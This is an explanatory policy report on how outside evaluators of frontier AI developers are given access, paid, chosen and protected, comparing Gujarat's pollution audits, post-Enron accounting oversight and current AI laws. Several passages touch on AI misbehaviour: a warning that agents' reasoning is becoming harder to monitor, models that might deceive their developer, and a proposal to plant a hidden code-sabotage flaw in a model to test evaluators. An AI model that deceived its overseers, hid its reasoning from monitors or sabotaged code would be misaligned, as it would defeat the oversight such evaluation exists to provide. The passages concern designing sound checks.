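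In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as an internal staff survey, but contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company can avoid a dispute about redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the draft, so evaluators need the right to comment on omissions as well as redactions.

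### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that each had violated its policies more than once. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

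Balesni and Korbak, both dismissed by OpenAI, said the company objected to their contact with evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

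Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and that the IT department had not removed it.

The public evidence is not enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and METR declined to comment. The accounts do seem to agree that work with an outside evaluation group was part of the complaint, since OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" that work, in NPR's paraphrase. That statement doesn't show whether the researchers disclosed something they should have kept secret or only did what their jobs required.

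Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers, the firings may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Apollo's later terms restrict contact with staff more than METR's private interviews would.

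### Remedies for disputes over disclosure

A company could publish only a summary and give the full report to a body that can act on it. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does this through the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can compare the two versions and question management about the differences. The committee is separate from OpenAI's management but part of the organisation that controls the company. A regulator would be more independent, and the American nuclear regulator has long read confidential peer reviews without publishing them. But the public would gain little if the regulator neither acted on the report nor commented on it. The regulator could at least state whether the summary fairly represented the full report.

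No neutral body currently settles disputes over redactions. Transluce can appeal no further than the board committee. Anthropic's second- and third-tier evaluators can object in public, but the disputed passage stays out. An arbitrator that both sides accepted in advance could read the passage and require the company to state whether it was protecting customers, a trade secret or security. The arbitrator could also find a compromise, such as publishing a range instead of an exact figure, or releasing the details of a vulnerability once the company had fixed it. If the company missed the deadline to object, the evaluator could publish.

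An arbitrator would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real secret from an embarrassing fact, and would be one more person who knows the secret. Arbitration would therefore suit a few important disputes better than disagreements over every deleted sentence.

Employees need different protection. Written rules could permit them to discuss anything within the agreed scope of an evaluation without a manager present. Evaluators are already bound to confidentiality, so telling them something does not disclose it to the public or a competitor. The company could still punish someone who gave an evaluator material outside that scope, such as a customer's data. Before dismissing an employee over contact with evaluators, it could be required to show its evidence to someone outside management, who would check whether the employee had broken a written rule.

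## Paying and choosing evaluators so that they stay independent

An evaluator with a full right to publish may still soften a report to keep a client or its access to a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence, according to The Indian Express.

### What each kind of evaluator stands to gain

A private auditor wants its clients to hire it again and may hope to sell them other services. A nonprofit that refuses developers' money still needs developers to keep giving it access, and it needs donors. Both therefore have reasons to report favorably on developers, but donors can push results in the opposite direction. If an evaluator's main funders believe that AI is extremely dangerous, it may raise money more easily with an alarming report than with a reassuring one.

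Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Many people with the right skills come from AI companies, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that they may own shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are evaluating.

Governments answer to the public, but they also want a strong AI industry and buy AI systems themselves. In February 2025 the British government renamed its testing institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. In the United States, CAISI tests Anthropic's models while other parts of the government have been in dispute with the company. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.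 A government finding about Anthropic's models, good or bad, could therefore help one side in that dispute.

### When leniency pays

An inequality expresses the temptation for a paid auditor. Let *F* be the future fees it would lose by writing a strict report, *p* the chance that someone discovers a lenient one, and *L* what the auditor would lose if that happened. Leniency pays when

*F* > *p* × *L*

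Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and will renew the contract for five years only if the report is favourable. The fees at stake, *F*, are then $10 million. If the evaluator is lenient, it has a 10% chance of being discovered and losing $40 million in fines and business from other clients. The expected loss is $4 million, so leniency leaves the evaluator $6 million better off. It would be better off being honest if the chance of discovery rose above 25%, the loss rose above $100 million, or the fees at stake fell below $4 million.

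The inequality leaves out conscience, and many evaluators would report a serious problem however much it hurt their own interests. It helps identify arrangements that work only if evaluators are willing to do that. Leniency can also be unintentional, because an auditor who has come to see things from a client's point of view may read doubtful evidence generously without noticing.

In frontier AI, *p* is probably low, because outsiders can seldom repeat a test on a confidential model and a mistaken reassurance about a rare disaster may go unnoticed for years. *L* is limited because an evaluator can't lose more than it has, and a small one with a single large client has little to lose besides that client. For a nonprofit that charges nothing, *F* is the value of future access. Some precautions against leaks also make evaluators more dependent. If a developer bars its embedded evaluators from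 working at a rival at the same time, they have no second client to fall back on if they displease the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

The main experimental evidence on these incentives comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

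Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably making up some of their readings.

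The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
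4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The researchers commissioned their own survey about six months after the last audits and found that plants also polluted less under the new system, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

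In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented readings.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the work, and a flat fee without re-checks would leave room for bribes. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped.

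Two features of the experiment limit its use as a model for AI. About 30% of the plants filed no audit each year under either system, so the reform improved the audits without increasing their number. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the result doesn't show that a pool would stay independent if the audited companies paid into it and could stop doing so.

### Which results carry over to AI

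The findings about who chooses and pays the auditor carry over best to AI evaluation, because they concern the auditor's motives and would apply to almost any kind of test. Gujarat's auditors were already certified and subject to a three-year limit, but this did not keep them honest while the plants hired them and nobody checked their work. The finding about fees also applies, because an evaluator paid only enough for a week of automated benchmarks can't do a month of expert red-teaming, however independent it is.

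Re-checks and accuracy bonuses are harder to apply to AI because they depend on a correct answer that can be measured. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar numbers, but two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model without either being wrong, as the American and British institutes did on their joint reading test. A second measurement is even less useful for settling whether a model would deceive its developer. A bonus for agreeing with the checker might also lead evaluators to copy the checker's methods, including its blind spots.

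Some parts of an AI evaluation have a right answer. A checker could rerun a benchmark on the same checkpoint with the same settings, recount the transcripts to see whether they support the reported totals, or confirm that a monitoring system covers the machines listed in the report. These checks would require the developer to keep the checkpoint and the logs.

For the rest, a checker could create a case where the right answer is known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, a trusted body could train a hidden flaw into a model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code, and place it among the models that evaluators examine. An evaluator might miss the flaw through carelessness, lack of skill or leniency, so the test would measure all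 three together. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because an artificial flaw may be easier to find than one that arose naturally in training.

Random assignment is difficult with so few evaluators. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms that could all do the same standardised work, whereas SecureBio's experts on biological weapons can't stand in for Goodfire's experts on models' internal activity. Gujarat's regulator could also respond to an honest report by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, but an honest report on an AI model may inform the public without giving the developer much reason to change anything.

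### Financial auditing after Enron

American companies still pay their own financial auditors, and regulators rely on inspections and penalties to keep the auditors honest. The present system dates from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

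In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than Enron could pay it. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. Honesty has to be in the interest of the people who write the report as well as their employer.

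Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board sets auditing standards with the SEC's approval, inspects firms' work, investigates misconduct, and can fine or ban auditors. It inspects every year the firms with the most public clients, and the others at least every three years. Public companies fund most of its budget through a compulsory fee based on their market value.

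The act also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

According to the board's published figures, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The American arms of the four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Inspectors therefore regularly find faults in work that clients had accepted. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and these rates probably overstate how often audits in general fall short because the board picks many of the riskier ones to inspect.

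Inspection appears to change how auditors behave. Some countries kept the board's inspectors out, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. He found in 2016 that the auditors open to inspection were more willing to report problems at companies listed in the United States. Who pays seems to matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies rated the same company more differently when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

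Inspections also depend on surprise. The accounting firm KPMG hired former employees of the board, and between 2015 and 2017 its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" for AI on the PCAOB. They would add a tiered accreditation programme with separate specialist endorsements, since few organisations could competently examine all three of biological risk, computer security and company governance. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Until such a body exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of the auditors'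 work.

An AI inspectorate would have a harder job than the PCAOB. Accountants work to detailed standards and keep files that an inspector can read later. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, and an embedded evaluator's evidence usually stays on the developer's computers. To check METR's work at Anthropic, an inspector would need Anthropic's permission or a legal right to enter.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

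Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying for the work directly while accepting that the money should come from elsewhere. Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term, as it proposed in June, but says the importance and urgency of the work justify paying Accenture.

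Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic, the company it evaluates, and earns money by helping to sell Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies would form a joint business group, train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, and sell a package that helps large companies adopt Claude Code. Tens of thousands of Accenture's own developers would also use Claude Code, in what Anthropic's chief executive described as the company's largest deployment of the tool.

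A critical report on Claude could cost Accenture more than its evaluation fees, because it might discourage the clients to whom Accenture recommends Claude. In the inequality, *F* includes that business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had also announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but would give it the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI. The contract allows it to do so, since the agreement is not exclusive on either side, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

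The case for using Accenture anyway is that it can hire on a scale that nonprofits can't, it knows how businesses use AI, and its clients would blame it if it recommended a dangerous product. With annual revenue of about $70 billion, it also doesn't rely on any one developer. But Andersen was also large and had a reputation to protect. Faculty's staff are in a position more like that of Andersen's Houston partners, because much of their work may depend on Anthropic.

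On the day of the announcement, AI researchers published their open letter on embedded evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions: evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on the evaluation's findings. Accenture fails the second condition. In October, Anthropic set out its own criteria, which Clubic summarises as requiring that evaluators own no part of the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may meet that standard, but it is harder to see how Faculty's evaluation team does while Anthropic pays for its work.

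A contract can satisfy the letter's third condition by offering a fixed fee whatever the evaluator finds. But if the developer decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator's future income still depends on its findings. The conditions that *The Straits Times* quotes don't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so they leave the evaluator with an incentive to please the developer.

### METR's donors and access

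METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation, but METR approved the final text. Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's funders as individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including UK AISI.

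David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's donation policy doesn't completely answer them, because a company's investors aren't necessarily its executives. METR could address this by publishing how much it receives from people with a stake in any developer. Its public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in November is better evidence of its independence than the policy is.

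METR still needs access, and it would lose its most extensive project if Anthropic asked it to leave. That would hurt Anthropic too, because the public would notice the departure of its best-known evaluator. A less prominent group whose reports need Anthropic's approval has no such protection. UK AISI partly funds METR through a donation, which is relevant when the two agree about a model.

### Evaluators with other business: Scale AI and Goodfire

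Scale AI had a conflict of interest before Accenture did. In February 2025, it announced that it would develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Developers could have Scale run the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure.

Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers. A company like this can write a test, sell data that helps models pass it, and certify the improvement. Even if it keeps the two businesses apart, it has reason to avoid embarrassing its largest data customers. Scale also gained an ownership conflict in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. An evaluator that met the open letter's conditions when it signed a contract could fail them a few months later, so evaluators need to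 disclose changes as well as existing ties.

The possibility of a takeover by the developer can also influence an evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have more to gain from leniency than to lose, because no plausible fine or loss of accreditation would come close to $5 billion. A contract could forbid the developer from buying its evaluator for some years after the assessment.

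### The removal of CAISI's director

A government can cite a conflict of interest to remove someone for political purposes. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post.

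Past employment can create a conflict of interest, because a director might go easy on former colleagues or be hard on a company he left on bad terms. But Burns had removed the financial conflict, and CAISI could have dealt with the rest by having someone else make decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials worked for an administration that was in a dispute with Anthropic, so it is difficult to tell whether they were concerned about impartiality or wanted to keep out people linked to an opponent.

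A published rule would make the two easier to distinguish. If it required every senior official to sell shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about a former employer for a fixed period, outsiders could see whether the government applied the same standard to people from other developers.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can lower the fees at stake, raise the chance of discovery or raise the evaluator's loss if caught. The table again uses the invented evaluator with $10 million of future fees at stake, a 10% chance of discovery and a $40 million loss if caught.

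| Change | *F* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | 10% | $40m | $4m | Yes |
| Accreditation, which adds $20m to the loss | $10m | 10% | $60m | $6m | Yes |
| Rotation after one more year | $2m | 10% | $40m | $4m | No |
| Independent re-checks of a random 20% of reports | $10m | 26% | $40m | $10.5m | No, narrowly |
| Assignment and payment by a third party | $0 | 10% | $40m | $4m | No |

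The row on re-checks is based on an assumed 90% chance that a re-check detects leniency. This adds an 18% chance of discovery, independent of the original 10%. Re-checks in AI would probably detect leniency less often.

Accrediting evaluators does little if nobody checks their work, because even a large penalty is a weak deterrent when the chance of discovery is tiny. Gujarat's accreditation system failed for this reason. Accreditation can still keep out incompetent evaluators and those with undisclosed conflicts of interest, which may justify it in a new field.

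**Rotation** looks better in the table than it would be in practice. An auditor known for leniency may attract other clients after losing the first, so *F* would not fall as far as $2 million. Koivula and Tlaie favour rotation, citing British rules for listed companies. But an evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and rotation would replace it with one that knows less about where to look. Replacing only the evaluator's team leader would lose less knowledge.

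**Cooling-off periods** stop someone from evaluating a company just before or after working for it. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions. One danger they address, as the KPMG case shows, is that an inspector's new employer may profit from what the inspector knows. But frontier AI has few specialists, and two years away from the field would leave an expert well behind. A ban on dealing with one former employer would sacrifice less expertise than a ban on working in the industry.

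**A pooled fund** goes further by separating the evaluator's income from the developer's approval. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with input from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. At mid-2025 spending levels, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion among the top companies, each would have paid about $10–50 million. In an old precedent for sharing the cost, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the inspection organisation TÜV.

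Five such contributions would raise $50–250 million a year, compared with UK AISI's budget of roughly $80–90 million. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years shows that the money is available. It amounts to $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. If Anthropic had offered that sum to a pooled fund, it could have paid for most of the fund alone, although setting one up would still have required time and the agreement of others.

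Capital spending is a poor basis for the contributions because a developer that rents computing power spends much less on data centres than one that builds them. Spending on training, whether on owned or rented computers, would be fairer. A more serious weakness is that contributors could leave. If two companies provided most of the money, the fund's managers might avoid evaluators those companies disliked, and the fund would then have the conflict of interest instead of the evaluator. Binding commitments for several years would reduce this risk.

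**A compulsory levy**, like the PCAOB's fee, would prevent developers from threatening to withdraw funding, but it needs a law. Direct government funding needs no contribution from developers, but it makes evaluators depend on politicians. CAISI's small budget and the pause in its reports illustrate the dangers of this dependence. A levy paid to a body with its own board, at a rate set in law, seems the most secure of these options, because neither a company nor an agency head could cut the money in response to one report.

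**Assignment by a third party** matters more than the source of the money. A developer that pays into a shared fund but still selects its evaluators can favour friendly ones. Purely random assignment wouldn't suit frontier AI, but the fund could list the groups qualified for a subject and draw one from the list. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as poor security or work for a rival, and the fund would decide. With only two or three qualified groups, each would expect to examine the same developer again, so the fund would also have to pay to train new evaluators.

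In the most promising arrangement for AI, which resembles Gujarat's, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator and pay a fee that covers the work, and others would independently check the parts that anyone can measure. Developers could start most of this voluntarily, but they could also refuse to admit the chosen evaluator unless a binding contract or a law prevented them.

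## From voluntary pledges to legal duties

An evaluation is binding if a developer can't lawfully refuse it. Its effect depends on who must undergo it, who carries it out, what access the evaluator gets, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. For example, a duty to hire an auditor accomplishes little if the company can decide what the auditor sees.

### The White House Accord

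On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers of control are monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the clause quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

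That clause sets a low standard because the company decides what its controls are meant to do, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The signatories also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, and its commitments include no minimum level of access and no duty to publish.

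If an auditor finds a problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, but it would struggle to prove a breach of commitments this vague. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

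### The EU's powers and the Code of Practice

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now take these steps:

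1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
4. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

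If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission chooses when to use these powers, and no model has to pass a Commission evaluation before release. The Act also does not require the Commission to publish its findings.

The Act also lets developers carry out the routine evaluations themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, additionally requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's requirements. The second applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the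 company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since repeating a full evaluation for every minor update would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a new model is similarly safe, and outside evaluators would be useful partly for checking that judgement. A company could also offer terms so restrictive that good evaluators declined, and then report that it had found nobody.

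OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly had passed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

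The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the audits will apply to frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire an independent third party every year to check that it follows the framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

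A bad audit can have legal consequences because developers must comply with their frameworks as well as publish them (DLA Piper, 2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum.

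The main weakness is that the developer writes the standard for its own audit. A company that promises only to "consider" testing whether its models can help with biological weapons can pass more easily than one that promises to test every model, so the audit could encourage vaguer promises. The act limits this by listing subjects that every framework must address, including third-party evaluations and the risks of using models internally.

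The Illinois act's definition of "deploy" also makes testing before release easier. It excludes any case in which a developer gives a model to someone mainly to research or evaluate it, so developers can give evaluators an unreleased model without triggering the disclosures that the act requires at deployment.

### California and New York

The Illinois law was modeled on California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit like the one in Illinois. In California a developer must disclose how much it used third-party evaluators, so it can comply by reporting that it used none. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from self-reporting to independent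 verification.

Two California bills from 2025 take other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill resembles Ball's proposal for licensed private governance bodies and has the same risk that those bodies would compete by being lenient. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct, but it would create no general duty for frontier developers to undergo an audit. Neither bill is among the state frontier safety laws that the sponsors of the main federal bill listed in July 2026.

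### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create two levels of outside examination. Large developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would undergo an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, so a company could not pass the audit with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

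Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a government licence. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it kept its promises. The process would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
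2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any time, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

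The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The consequences would be less certain for a serious problem that fell short of an imminent catastrophe. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to respond to a report, but it does not directly require the developer to carry out its recommendations. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

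The bill would also let federal and participating state officials challenge a redaction, and a Commerce Department official could read the original before deciding whether it was justified. The verifier and the public would have no equivalent right to start a review.

Verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. To overcome it, a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity could attract qualified organisations that a single lawsuit would ruin, but it would also make leniency less risky for verifiers. The main remaining deterrent would be losing their licence, which the bill would require if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately safe and they had not flagged the problem.

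The bill is far from becoming law. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but the president could veto any bill they pass.

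The original bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on third-party audits of frontier developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois act as a target. If that bill passed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. One of Trahan's changes would have the bill override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

Other members of Congress want the government to do the testing. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes them as pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

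### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is evaluated | By whom | Access | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signatories that train and deploy frontier models | Outsider the company chooses | Not specified | Board committee | Company is expected to fix the problem |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | AI Office or experts it appoints | Model and source code on demand | Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines up to 3% of turnover |
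| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Evaluators the company chooses, with two exceptions | "Adequate" for the test | AI Office | Company reassesses the risk; AI Office can use its powers |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Auditor the company hires | Set by the act | State officials; public sees a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
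| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside evaluation | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Large developers | Auditor the company hires | Records, staff and systems | Officials; public sees a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations |
| FRONTIER Act verification (bill) | Very large developers | Licensed verifier the company hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Government sees the full report; public sees a redacted one | Written response; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |

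### A right of access or a duty to hire

Of these instruments, only the EU AI Act lets someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act give auditors rights of access, but only after the developer has hired them. None of these instruments gives a university group or nonprofit that suspects a problem the right to examine the model. The Accord calls for companies to work with an outsider but doesn't guarantee that person any access.

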